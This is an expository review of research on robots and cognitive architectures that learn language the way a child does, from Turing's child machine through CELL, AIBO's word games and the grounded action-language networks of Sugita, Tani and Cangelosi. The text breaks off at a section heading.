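# Robots and Cognitive Architectures That Learn Language Like a Child: Methods, Results and the Question of Understanding

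## The idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a child

Developmental robotics builds robots that acquire skills in stages, using theories of how infants develop. Since the late 1990s, some researchers in the field have tried to teach machines language this way. So have a few builders of cognitive architectures, which are single designs for memory, attention, decision and learning meant to support many mental tasks. The learners usually start with few words or none. A tutor, either a person or a program in that role, shows the learner things, names them, corrects mistakes and sometimes gives rewards. The lessons follow a curriculum that usually runs from simple to complex. Text-trained models, such as those behind today's chatbots, instead learn language mainly from very large amounts of writing.

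Teaching a machine as one teaches a child combines staged teaching, a body and conversation. The body may be real or simulated, but the learner must be able to sense things and act on them so that it can connect words to what it senses and does. In conversation, tutor and learner respond to each other, so a mistake can change what the tutor says next. Few systems have all three. Some converse with a person in typed sentences but have no body, while others have a body but learn from a fixed set of recorded commands in no particular order. The research programme has also stayed small. In 2023, *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) still presented its developmental proposal as an alternative to two mainstream approaches to AI, deep learning with large language models and hand-built symbolic programs.

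### From Turing's child machine to Cog

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the best-known statement of the idea in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He thought a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game. He programmed about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to fill the store by hand, even if they discarded none of their work.

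Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because then the program would be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

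He also explained why rewards and punishments alone are not enough for teaching. If the teacher has no other signal, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher therefore also needs some "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Once the pupil obeys orders, far fewer rewards and punishments are needed. This is an argument for teaching language early and using it to teach everything else.

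Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, which might be as simple as possible or might start with a complete system of logical inference. He also left open what to teach it first. Many people favoured something abstract like chess, but one could also give the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child: "Things would be pointed out and named". He thought researchers should try both starting points.

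Two years earlier, Turing had been more pessimistic about the second course. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, quotes a 1948 report in which he imagined a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that could roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. He thought a brain without a body could play games and break codes, but that learning languages, the "most human" of the activities he considered, seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. He also tried to train a simple machine, which he simulated with pencil and paper, using "pain" and "pleasure" signals, but it learned so slowly that he was disappointed.

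For the next few decades, most AI researchers pursued intelligence without a body. In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks ranks Turing's 1948 report above the famous paper. He took from the report the distinction between intelligence with and without a body, and the idea Turing called cultural search, that people learn largely from the other people around them.

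Brooks acted on both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Building Brains for Bodies* (August 1993), Brooks and Stein proposed a humanoid robot with vision, hearing, arms and "the beginnings of language". They planned to model its language learning on a child's. The robot would connect words to physical actions, practise taking turns, interpret tone of voice and facial expression, and use memorised phrases before building its own. Their software schedule ran to September 1997 and included "Proto language". The version they were then building was an immobile torso that had no arms, could not hear and saw in black and white.

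*Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) describes Cog, a robot built like a person from the waist up, with arms, 21 independently moving joints, and sensors for sight, sound, balance and the position of its own limbs. The paper's best example of staged learning is pointing. Cog first learned which eye movement would centre an object in its view. It then reused that map to learn which arm movement would point at the object, which was easier than learning to point from scratch. The group's robots could also find a face and the eyes in it, and copy a person's nod or shake of the head.

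None of that is language, and MIT News remarked that children learn to reach for a target very early on. Cog's results therefore support the claim that earlier skills can make later ones easier to learn, but give little support to the claim that words come next. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, raised an objection to the project that still divides the field. He thought Cog should have been a software simulation, because robotics research was really a software problem. Brooks and colleagues held that a real robot takes less work, since the world already provides gravity, friction and the behaviour of actual people, which a simulation has to compute. The better choice depends on what one wants to learn. A simulated learner can practise far more often than a physical one, but it meets only what its programmers thought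 to include.

By then other laboratories were asking similar questions. In April 2000 a workshop at Michigan State University, the first international meeting on the subject, brought together people who studied mental development in robots and in animals. A second series of workshops, on epigenetic robotics, began at Lund in Sweden the following year. Participants wanted designs that were not specific to one task, learning with no fixed end point, and a gradual increase in difficulty. Many also hoped to learn about children, since programming a theory of development into a robot requires specifying steps that a verbal theory can leave vague. The child-sized iCub became a favourite robot for this work.

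### The symbol grounding problem

Language gave researchers a particular reason to want machines with bodies. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition led you to more Chinese characters. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for someone who already had a first language and experience of the world, since codebreakers manage something like it. He thought it would be impossible to learn a first language this way, and a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position. He proposed building a system from the bottom up. It would learn from its senses which features distinguish horses from everything else, attach the name "horse"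 to that ability, and then define further words by combining names it already had. A word is grounded when the system's use of it is tied to what the system senses or does, and not only to other words. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of grounding amounts to understanding.

Part of Harnad's philosophical question can be tested by experiment. Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller make this case for robots in *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development*. A robot has to apply its words to real objects, seen from odd angles and in bad light, so researchers can test whether the link between word and object holds.

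### What children do

Any claim that a machine learns language like a child has to be checked against how children learn it. The usual order of the stages is well known, but the ages are rough averages, and healthy children differ by many months.

| Ability | Typical age |
|---|---|
| Looks at the right picture for a few common words | from about 6 months |
| Babbles in repeated syllables, such as "bababa" | about 6 to 10 months |
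| Says first words | about 12 months |
| Puts two words together | about 18 to 24 months |
| Makes short sentences with words like "the" and "of" | during the third year |

Children understand many more words than they say. A robot that picks up the right object on request has shown something like the comprehension of an infant, who may be months away from speaking. Vocabulary then grows very fast. Literate adults know perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 words, so a child has to learn several a day for years.

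The amount of speech behind this is small by the standards of machine learning. Estimates vary a good deal from family to family, but a few million words a year is a reasonable middle figure. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, a report on the work of the psychologist Chen Yu, puts the training data of large language models at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times the language a child ever hears. That gap is the main reason why the developmental route still interests people when text-trained models speak so well. If a child needs so little, something other than the quantity of words must be doing much of the work, and the body and the tutor are obvious candidates. (A brain shaped by evolution is another, and no robot has one.)

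Recent evidence suggests that children's ability to recognise words improves gradually, although some robot curricula treat each step in the table as the start of a new mechanism. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank et al., 2026) pooled 26 datasets covering 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to six years. In each experiment, a child saw two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and heard a sentence such as "Look at the ball!" Recordings of the child's eyes showed how soon the child looked at the correct picture and for how long.

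Accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of age, so children improved about as much between one and two years as between two and four. Reaction times fell along the kind of curve psychologists find when people practise a skill, and each child's performance grew steadier. Children who were quicker at the outset tended to gain vocabulary faster, but the researchers found no sign that getting quicker went along with learning more words. Most of the comparison is between different children of different ages, so the smooth curve describes the group, and any one child's progress may be less even. Many of the children came from educated families living near universities.

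Infants can hear the difference between two similar sounds before they can use it to learn two similar words. Psychologists at first explained this as a separate stage of development, but *Continuous developmental change can explain discontinuities in word learning* argues that steady improvement could produce the same apparent jump.

Designers of these machines have repeatedly drawn on child-directed speech, the simplified, repetitive speech that adults use with young children. It has short sentences, a higher and more varied pitch, and repeated nouns ("Look, a ball! Do you want the ball?"). The repetition helps a machine find words in a stream of sound. It is less certain how much children depend on child-directed speech. Adults in some cultures speak to infants much less than adults in others, yet the children learn to talk on roughly the same timetable, perhaps because they learn from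 speech they overhear.

Cross-situational learning is working out what a word refers to by comparing the situations in which it is heard. Someone who points at a rabbit and utters an unfamiliar word might mean the rabbit, its leg or its fur, and a learner cannot tell which from a single scene but can by comparing several. Suppose a learner sees a ball and a shoe and hears "dax" and "wug", then sees a ball and a cup and hears "dax" and "fep". Only the ball was present both times the learner heard "dax", so "dax" is probably the ball, and by elimination "wug" is the shoe and "fep" the cup.

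Oudeyer and colleagues describe a typical experiment in which adults encounter 18 invented words and 18 strange objects, four of each at a time, over 27 trials lasting a few minutes in all. Each word occurs six times, always with its own object, while any particular wrong object appears with it about once on average. An associative learner uses this pattern by keeping a running tally of how often each word occurs with each object. A hypothesis-testing learner holds one guess for each word and drops it when a later scene contradicts it. Models of both kinds usually take as input speech already cut into words and scenes already divided into objects, which a robot with a camera and a microphone does not have. Models from developmental robotics need less of this preparation, but Oudeyer and colleagues note that nobody had shown them to work at the scale of real-world input.

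Children also arrange their own evidence, which a tally leaves out. In one of Yu's studies, parents read a picture book to toddlers while both wore eye trackers. Oppenheimer reports that the toddlers' pointing reduced uncertainty about a word's meaning more than their parents' pointing did, and that the children learned words more efficiently when they led. If that holds generally, a machine that only listens lacks part of how children learn, however good its tutor is.

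### Four questions to ask of each system

Language-learning robots differ in how much their designers build in. Turing described both ends of the range, a machine like a blank notebook and one with ready-made logic. A robot that starts with a speech recogniser, a list of object categories and a grammar has less to learn than an infant, so the same score is weaker evidence of learning.

A robot that obeys a command may have linked one sound to one picture, or it may have learned that "push" goes with any object it can name. The difference is easy to miss in a video.

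It matters who taught the robot. An engineer who knows exactly what it can hear is a very different tutor from a member of the public, and both differ from a program that fills in sentence templates.

A learner tested on the sentences it trained on may have memorized them, so careful experimenters set aside some sentences, called held-out sentences, and use them only for testing. The odds of guessing correctly also matter, because a robot choosing at random among four objects will be right a quarter of the time on average.

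## The first machines to learn words from sight and sound, 1999 to 2003

Around 2000, two projects tried to teach words with less of the pre-divided speech and scenes that most models of word learning relied on. At the MIT Media Laboratory, Deb Roy and Alex Pentland presented a program in *Learning words from sights and sounds* (2002) that had to find words in recordings of adults playing with babies. At Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, Luc Steels and Frédéric Kaplan described in *AIBO's first words* how they taught words to a robot dog by talking to it. The MIT program got no feedback, whereas a tutor could correct the robot dog on the spot, and the Paris group thought such correction made the difference between learning words and failing to.

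### How CELL finds a word

Roy first described the MIT program, CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), in his 1999 doctoral thesis. People do not pause between words, so a learner has to discover where each word starts and stops. It also has to group objects into kinds, so that two different toy dogs count as the same kind, and match the right sound to each kind. Earlier models mostly handled these problems one at a time, but CELL handles them together by searching for stretches of sound that reliably predict what is in view.

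CELL first turns sound into estimates of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, such as the "d" in "dog". For each 10-millisecond slice of speech, a neural network estimates how probable each of about 40 sounds is. The researchers had trained this network beforehand on transcribed American English. They did so because six-month-old babies can already tell the sounds of their language apart. On its own, the network would label slightly under 60% of the slices correctly. CELL works out the most probable sequence of phonemes and treats each boundary between phonemes as a possible start or end of a word. Any stretch between two boundaries counts as a possible word if it contains a vowel. To compare two stretches, CELL calculates how well the phonemes of each would account for the sound of the other, so that a slurred "dog" can still match a clear one.

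CELL reduces the pictures in a similar way. It finds the outline of a toy against a plain background and, for every pair of points on the outline, records the distance between them relative to the size of the toy and the angle between the edges at those points. A tally of all the pairs describes the silhouette, and it stays the same if the toy moves closer or turns within the picture. The difference between two tallies $X$ and $Y$ is $\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2/(x_i+y_i)$, which is zero for identical silhouettes. Since a toy looks different from each side, CELL stores tallies for fifteen views of each toy and compares two toys by their four best-matching views. *Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition* (Roy, 2003), a later account, adds a tally for colour, which uses the proportions of red and green in each pixel to reduce the effect of changes in lighting.

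CELL's short-term memory holds the last five utterances, each with the object in view at the time. When a new utterance arrives, CELL searches the other stored utterances for any stretch of sound that recurs with a similar shape in view. It copies each recurring pair of sound and shape into long-term memory as a guess and permanently discards the rest. Many of these guesses are wrong, such as the guess that "the" goes with balls, which CELL stores if an adult says "the" twice while holding a ball.

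### Sorting good guesses from bad

CELL sorts the guesses by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It takes one guess, say the sound "dog" with a toy dog, and compares it with all the guesses in long-term memory. Let $A$ be 1 for a guess that sounds similar enough and 0 otherwise, and let $V$ be 1 for a guess that looks similar enough and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is

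$$I(A;V)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}P(A=i,V=j)\,\log\frac{P(A=i,V=j)}{P(A=i)\,P(V=j)}$$

where $i$ and $j$ each take the values 0 and 1, and each probability is a share of the guesses in memory. The fraction compares how often two outcomes occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. If sound and shape are unrelated, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

Here is an example with invented counts. Suppose long-term memory holds 200 guesses, and CELL is evaluating "dog" with a toy dog.

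| | Looks like the toy dog | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like "dog" | 36 | 4 |
| Does not | 4 | 156 |

By chance, 8 guesses would fall in the top left cell, since a fifth of the guesses sound right and a fifth look right. With logarithms to base 2, the four terms are 0.39, −0.06, −0.06 and 0.22, so the mutual information is about 0.49 bits. Suppose instead that CELL is evaluating the sound "yeah", which adults say whatever toy they are holding. If 40 guesses sound like "yeah" and 8 of those show something like a dog, sound and shape coincide as often as they would by chance, and the mutual information is zero.

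The counts depend on what "similar enough" means, and CELL has no fixed rule for that, so for each guess it tries many pairs of limits, one for sound and one for shape, and keeps the pair that gives the highest mutual information. Suppose a looser sound limit in the example matched 40 more guesses, with sounds like "doll" and "door", none of them heard with a toy dog. The mutual information would fall from 0.49 to 0.20 bits, so CELL would keep the tighter limit. If the best value passes a threshold, the guess becomes an entry in CELL's vocabulary, with a sound, a shape and the permitted variation around each. CELL then deletes the other guesses that the entry covers. Roy set the threshold by hand to get the best performance.

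The search over limits also lets words and visual categories influence each other. The shape limit widens to include two differently shaped toy dogs if that makes the sound "dog" a better predictor of what is in view, even though no rule in the program groups them together.

### Six adults, their babies and 42 toys

Roy and Pentland recorded six adults playing with their babies, who were eight to eleven months old and could not yet say any words. The 42 objects they played with were balls, toy dogs, shoes, keys, toy horses, cars and trucks, six of each. Each pair played for six sessions over two days, taking one object at a time out of a box. The researchers did not ask the adults to teach words, and the recordings include singing and laughing. They contain about 7,600 utterances and 37,000 words, of which only about one in thirteen referred directly to the object in play. An adult holding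 a car was quite likely to say something like "Look at it go!" without naming the car.

A camera on a robotic arm photographed each toy from 209 positions. For every utterance, CELL received fifteen randomly chosen pictures of the toy then in play. It used shape but not colour, and learned from each adult's speech separately. The researchers then examined the fifteen highest-scoring entries for each adult, leaving out noises like "vroom" because they could not say exactly where such words began and ended. For comparison, they ran a learner that ignored the pictures and kept the stretches of sound that recurred most often.

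| Average over six adults | CELL | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Entry starts and stops exactly where an English word does | 28% | 7% |
| Entry is a single English word, give or take an article, an ending or a consonant at either edge | 72% | 31% |
| Entry is such a word, and its picture fits | 57% | 13% |

As expected, CELL was better at matching words to pictures than the learner that had only sound, but seeing the toy also helped it work out what the words were (first two rows). CELL did better for all six adults on every measure, except that for one adult the sound-only learner found exact word boundaries more often, 33% against 20%. The sound-only learner also picked up "go", "yes", "no" and "baby", which CELL missed. Roy and Pentland suggested that children may use both methods at once, storing some words before knowing their meanings.

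The share of entries with a fitting picture varied widely around the average, from 25% for one adult to 84% for another. Even in the best case the vocabulary was small. That adult's list has eleven correct entries out of thirteen, but three of them are "key", and "ball" and "shoe" appear twice each. This leaves seven different words, which cover five of the seven kinds of object. One of those words is "fire", from a fire truck.

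The researchers judged what CELL had stored but did not test whether it could recognise those words in new speech or apply them to toys it had not seen, so the scores are little evidence of how well it could generalise. CELL's task was also easier than a baby's, because each utterance came with a single object on a plain background, and the researchers had used video of the sessions to decide which object that was. A baby has to work out what the adult is talking about, a problem that models trained on one child's head-camera recordings also faced much later. The test was harder for CELL in one respect, because it treated every utterance as if the baby were looking at the toy, and often the baby was not.

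Another limit is the five-utterance memory, which works only if adults repeat a word soon after saying it. Roy and Pentland checked how often this happens in transcripts of 20 other families playing at home. Of 615 words for things a child could perceive directly, 21.6% recurred within five utterances. Extending the memory to twenty utterances raised the figure only to 27.5% and steeply increased the amount of searching. So in ordinary talk CELL would never have stored most of the words it was designed to learn.

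### CELL in a robot

CELL also ran live in a robot called Toco, which had a camera in its right eye, a beak that moved when it spoke and feathers that rose when it heard someone. A person put an object in front of the robot and described it, and the robot repeated the phonemes it had detected. In a pilot experiment, one user described eight objects in 100 utterances. From these, Roy reports, the robot learned that English colour words come before shape words, which it stored as a single statistic. It could then combine the two kinds of word to describe an object. For example, Roy writes, it might call an apple a "red ball" without having seen an apple or heard that phrase. It could also find the "brown dog" among several objects and turn to look at it.

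Roy (2002), in *Learning Visually Grounded Words and Syntax of Natural Spoken Language*, called CELL's entries grounded but not symbolic. He pointed out that mutual information is symmetric, so for CELL the picture of a dog could just as well be a label for the sound "dog". He also counted it as a limitation that the system could talk and listen but not act. He thought a second program, DESCRIBER, came closer to having symbols. It learned from about 500 hand-transcribed spoken descriptions of computer-drawn rectangles. It sorted words into classes, so having met "large blue square" it could produce "small red rectangle". Listeners picked the right rectangle from its descriptions 81.3% of the time, against 89.8% for descriptions by the person who had taught it.

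### AIBO and the classification game

*Social Learning and Verbal Communication With Humanoid Robots* (Steels, 2001) gave a different explanation of why children learn words so fast. Steels argued that neural networks that learn from a stream of examples need an enormous amount of time and carefully prepared data. He thought a child learns from exchanges with someone who wants something, such as a pen. The child guesses what the other person wants and finds out at once whether the guess was right.

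Steels built his experiments around language games, short scripted exchanges about a shared scene. In the Talking Heads experiment, software agents looked through cameras at geometric figures on a whiteboard, and one agent had to guess which figure another had named with an invented word. Steels describes the experiment at length in *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015). The first run, in the summer of 1999, comprised 400,000 games among just under 2,000 agents, and Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that the agents invented 8,000 words and settled on a core of about 100.

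The robot experiment used English words, and one of the players was a person. AIBO was a robot dog that Sony sold for entertainment, with a camera, two microphones and more than a thousand built-in behaviours. Steels and Kaplan left those behaviours running and added the language software, with a second computer for speech recognition. The robot could therefore wander off in the middle of a lesson, and sessions went badly when its simulated mood was lethargic.

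In a typical lesson, the tutor tells the sitting robot to stand, a command it already knows, to make it concentrate. The tutor holds up a ball and says "look". The robot turns its head to the ball, tries to touch it, looks up at the tutor and looks back. The tutor says "ball". The robot doesn't know the word yet, so it says "Ball?" to check that the speech recogniser got it right, and the tutor says "yes". The robot then stores the word with what its camera sees. On another occasion the tutor might ask what the object is. If the robot answers "ball", the tutor says "good". If it answers "Smiley", the tutor says no and gives the right word, and the robot again repeats the word for confirmation. The tutor can also suggest a wrong name to see whether the robot rejects it.

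The robot stores the colours of the whole camera picture, background included, as a table of 256 numbers. Given a new picture, it finds the nearest stored one, using the same measure of difference as CELL, and says the word that goes with it. "Ball" is then a set of stored pictures that share a name. Steels and Kaplan left the background in because they thought a program could reliably separate an object from it only if it already knew what the object looked like. The robot can learn a word from a single example. When the light or the room changes, it makes more mistakes until it has stored new pictures.

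*Social Language Learning*, Steels's 2003 chapter on the same experiment, explains how links between words and pictures gain and lose strength. Each link has a score, and the robot says the word with the highest score. If the tutor approves, that score goes up and the scores of competing links go down. If the tutor disapproves, the score goes down, and a correction creates a new link if there was none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of the ball has a link to "Smiley" at 0.6 and one to "ball" at 0.5. The robot says "Smiley", the tutor says no, and that link falls to 0.4. Next time the robot says "ball" and hears "good", so "ball" rises to 0.6 and "Smiley" drops to 0.3. The robot now says the right word more often, and each approval strengthens the link further. The agents in the Talking Heads experiment used the same rule.

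It is unclear how much this scoring contributed to the robot's results. In the original paper, Steels and Kaplan mention a running score for each link as a more sophisticated option. They say they chose the simplest possible methods so that the robot could keep up with the tutor in conversation.

### Do words help to form categories?

The robot had to name three objects: a red ball, a yellow puppet called Smiley and a toy dog called Poo-chi. In four separate runs, each starting with no names, it gave the right name between 80% and 85% of the time on average, counting the mistakes it made while learning. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

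Steels and Kaplan then removed parts of the game. In one experiment the robot walked around freely, and the tutor named an object on seeing the robot look at it, with no questioning or correction. This produced 150 pictures, 50 for each object, and the same learning method did much worse on them.

| Object | Conversation | Watching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 92% | 84% |
| Smiley | 86% | 54% |
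| Poo-chi | 66% | 40% |
| All three | 82% | 59% |

In the other experiment they also took away the words. They gave 164 pictures from the conversations to a standard program that sorts items into groups without labels. It found eight groups, which did not correspond to the three objects. The largest contained 20 pictures of Poo-chi, 24 of the ball and 25 of Smiley. If each object is matched to a single group, 30% of the pictures are in the right place. If every group is named after its most common object, the figure is 47%, but this is generous because choosing those names requires knowing the answers. Steels and Kaplan suspected that the program had sorted the pictures by lighting and background.

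They were arguing against what they called the labelling theory, the view that a child first forms categories by looking at the world and then learns what other people call them. If that were right, they reasoned, the program should have found something like the three objects. Such programs can also produce different groups each time they run, so two robots that learned this way would probably have different categories and be unable to talk to each other. They concluded that words must play a causal part in forming the categories that language uses. Steels also gives an example from human languages that a child could hardly learn just by looking at the world. In most African languages, he says, the front of a tree faces the same way as the speaker, so a car that English speakers would call "behind the tree" is described as in front of it.

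I think the experiments support a weaker conclusion. The robot had names to learn from and the sorting program did not, and a learner with the right answers will usually beat one without them. The choice of features also put the sorting program at a disadvantage, because a record of all the colours in the frame depends heavily on the background. CELL removes the background first, and a sorting program that did the same could not have been misled by it. Steels and Kaplan would reply that no method of separating objects from backgrounds is reliable in an ordinary room, but they did not test whether an unreliable one would have been good enough.

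The drop from 82% to 59% has a different cause. By the time the robot had processed a word, it was often looking at something else, so it stored the name with the wrong picture. Steels and Kaplan themselves say that conversation improved the data. They also scored each method on its own pictures, so a wrong picture could both impair learning and count as an error in the test. Testing both methods on the same clean pictures would have been fairer. The red ball did nearly as well without conversation because the robot had special hardware for following red things. Learning seems to depend on tutor and learner attending to the same object, and conversation is one way to arrange that.

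CELL also complicates the argument. Its visual categories depend on the words it hears, as Steels and Kaplan would expect, but nobody corrected it, so words can influence categories without a conversation. However, CELL's data already included much of the help a tutor gives a learner, because the recorded adults played with one toy at a time and the researchers matched each utterance to its toy.

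The robot dog's designers fixed much of the task in advance. They gave the speech recogniser a list of possible words, so the robot never had to find words in a stream of sound, which was CELL's main achievement. They also scripted the game, including when to ask for confirmation and what to do after a "no", and made colour the only feature the robot compared. Steels and Kaplan argued that the game makes inborn constraints on word meaning unnecessary because it narrows down what there is to learn. But the robot did not learn the game, so the script was itself an inborn constraint.

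The experiment also used only three objects, one of each kind. The robot could have treated "ball" as the name of one particular ball, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would have used the word for a blue one. Steels and Kaplan report that the method started to break down with about half a dozen objects. Searching all the stored pictures took too long for a fluent conversation, and giving every colour value equal weight when comparing pictures became less and less effective. Keeping only the most informative visual features helped, and Steels and Kaplan suggested adding learned rules once the robot had learned its first words.

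In their paper on the robot dog, Steels and Kaplan left action words, grammar and larger vocabularies to other work. They also left open how a learner could pick up or invent the games, which they called "clearly a very difficult problem". Steels later made a bolder claim, declaring the symbol grounding problem solved.

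## From single words to sentences tied to actions, 2005 to 2017

Sony's robot dog learned to say "ball" by storing pictures, but pictures could not have taught it "push". A push lasts several seconds, and a photograph of a robot touching a ball would fit "hit" or "touch" just as well. Short sentences add another problem. A learner that can only link the whole sentence "push red" to one movement will not understand "push blue", so it has to work out what each word contributes.

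Around 1990 researchers showed that a recurrent network, which feeds part of its own activity back into itself and so retains some information about earlier inputs, can learn grammatical patterns from strings of words alone. *Grounding language in action* (Rohlfing and Tani, 2011) describes later attempts to connect neural networks for language to a robot's senses and movements. These included a robot that Jun Tani and Yuuya Sugita built at the RIKEN institute in Japan and a simulated robot by Angelo Cangelosi and Thomas Riga.

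### A robot that learned verbs and nouns together

In *Learning Semantic Combinatoriality from the Interaction between Linguistic and Behavioral Processes* (2005), Sugita and Tani used a small wheeled robot with one arm and a colour camera. It always started from the same place, with a red object on its left, a blue one in the middle and a green one on its right. Its language had three verbs ("point", "push" and "hit") and six nouns ("red", "left", "blue", "center", "green" and "right"), which make eighteen two-word sentences. Because the objects kept their order, "red" and "left" meant the same thing, and the eighteen sentences described only nine actions. The researchers trained the robot on fourteen sentences and held out the other four.

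| | red / left | blue / center | green / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **point** | trained | trained | held out |
| **push** | held out | trained | trained |
| **hit** | trained | trained | trained |

The researchers withheld both names of an action at once, so the robot could not obey "push red" by treating it as another way of saying "push left". They produced the movements by steering the robot through each action ten times with a remote control. The robot also practised pushing the red object and pointing at the green one, but never together with a sentence.

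One recurrent network handled the words and another the movements. The word network learned to predict the next word of a sentence, and the movement network learned to predict the next motor commands and a few of the next sensor readings. The earlier words don't always determine the next one, because any of six nouns can follow "push". So each sentence had its own set of six numbers, which Sugita and Tani call the parametric bias, and the word network received them as a constant extra input throughout the sentence. The network's connections were the same for all sentences, and the six numbers determined which sentence it produced. These numbers all started at 0.5, and training adjusted them, along with the connections, to reduce prediction errors. The movement network had six such numbers for each recorded movement.

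To join the networks, the researchers made the numbers for a sentence and the numbers for its movement attract each other. If $p_s$ stands for the sentence's numbers and $p_b$ for the movement's, each round of training changed them like this:

$$p_s \leftarrow p_s+\Delta p_s+\gamma_L\,(p_b-p_s)\qquad\quad p_b \leftarrow p_b+\Delta p_b+\gamma_B\,(p_s-p_b)$$

Here $\Delta p_s$ and $\Delta p_b$ are the changes that would improve each network's own predictions, and $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_B$ set the strength of the attraction. Each set of numbers therefore has to work for its own network while staying close to the other set.

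To act on a sentence, the system keeps its connections fixed and searches for the six numbers that let the word network best predict that sentence. It then copies them into the movement network, which drives the motors and takes in sensor readings three times a second. The robot carried out the right action for all eighteen sentences, including the four it had not trained on. Sugita and Tani repeated the experiment with other sets of four held-out sentences and found a similar internal organisation. When they held out more than four, performance gradually declined.

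### Why the untrained sentences worked

The six numbers for each sentence define a point in a six-dimensional space. After training, the points for "push" formed nearly the same pattern as the points for "hit", but in another part of the space. In a two-dimensional example with invented coordinates, suppose "hit blue" is at (5, 7) and "hit red" is at (2, 8), so going from blue to red means moving 3 to the left and 1 up. If "push blue" is at (5, 3), then "push red" should be at (2, 4), even if the network was not trained on that sentence. Training arranges the points so that this works, without the network ever doing the sum.

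To find the source of the regularity, Sugita and Tani also trained each network alone. The word network alone arranged the sentences regularly, but without information about meaning, it had no basis for placing "point red" near "point left". The movement network alone sorted the movements into nine clusters in no regular pattern. When the two trained together, "point red" moved close to "point left", and the movement clusters took on the regular grammatical pattern of the sentences. The pushes of the red object, which the robot had practised without hearing a name for them, ended up where the word network put "push red".

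Sugita and Tani argued from this that one cannot point to where the system stores the meaning of "red", because the word has meaning only through pointing, pushing and hitting. If the system contains no separate symbols, there is nothing to ground, and the symbol grounding problem "might be regarded as a pseudo-problem". Their argument concerns the inside of the network, but the words still enter it as symbols. Each of the nine words switches on its own input unit, and the researchers fixed the number of words in advance. The robot also had no way to show that it could tell "red" from "left", because it saw the red object only on the left.

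A later experiment measured how many examples this kind of generalisation needs. In *A Sub-symbolic Process Underlying the Usage-based Acquisition of a Compositional Representation* (2008), Sugita and Tani trained a simulated robot on some of 36 actions, this time without sentences. The actions combined six coloured targets with six operations, such as moving up to the target or turning until it was 18 degrees off centre.

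| Actions trained | What the robot could do beyond them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing |
| 8 | Two new actions |
| 14 | New actions within two separate groups of colours and operations, but none across the groups |
| 21 | All the remaining actions |

The same network, trained with the same procedure on more examples, went from learning by rote to recombining freely. This fits the observation that infants use phrases like "lemme-see" as wholes before they use the parts. However, the test was easier than the one in 2005 because the system used 30 recordings of a new action to find that action's position, though the system's connections did not change.

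Longer sentences were harder to learn. In *Integrative Learning between Language and Action* (2010), Arie, Endo and colleagues trained a small humanoid robot on six sentences like "hold red" and six like "put red on blue", which it received letter by letter. After training, it succeeded in 82% of trials on the same twelve sentences. The "hold red" type formed the familiar grid, but the "put" sentences formed no regular pattern. The researchers suggested that the space might not have room for two patterns, or that a single verb, "put", gave the network too little to generalise from. Tani's group continued with larger predictive networks.

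### Learning a word from its definition

All these robots needed a demonstration of every action. People learn many words from explanations, and Harnad had proposed that a machine could do the same by combining names it had already grounded. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, call this grounding transfer. For example, someone who has seen horses and horns can learn "unicorn" from the description "horse with a horn".

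The experiment used two robots in a physics simulator, each with two arms and four wheels. One, the demonstrator, had preprogrammed movements. The other learned to imitate eight of these and connect each with a name, such as CLOSE_LEFT_ARM or MOVE_FORWARD. After the demonstrations ended, the learner received definitions in pidgin English. Five of them combined two basic actions, as in "GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM". Three more built on those, as in "CARRY is GRAB and MOVE_FORWARD".

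To learn GRAB, the network first receives the word CLOSE_LEFT_ARM, and the program records the motor forces the network produces without sending them to the motors. The network then receives the word GRAB, and the program corrects its output towards the recorded forces. The program repeats both steps with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM. In effect, the network learns the new word by rehearsing actions it can already perform.

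The learner acquired all sixteen words in each of ten runs. Cangelosi and Riga compared its final posture with the demonstrator's and found average errors of 0.08 for basic actions, 0.05 for the five actions defined from those and 0.09 for the last three. The path to the final posture became less accurate with each level of definition. On hearing PULL, the learner pressed both arms against an object and rolled backwards, dragging it. No one had shown it how to do this.

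The experiment supports Harnad's idea for one narrow kind of definition, "do both of these". The parser discarded "is" and "and", so the learner had no grammar to learn. The researchers also divided the network into modules for separate groups of joints, because earlier work had shown that the network needed this division to combine action words. The learner could also read the demonstrator's joint angles directly, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from what it sees.

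### Who did what to whom

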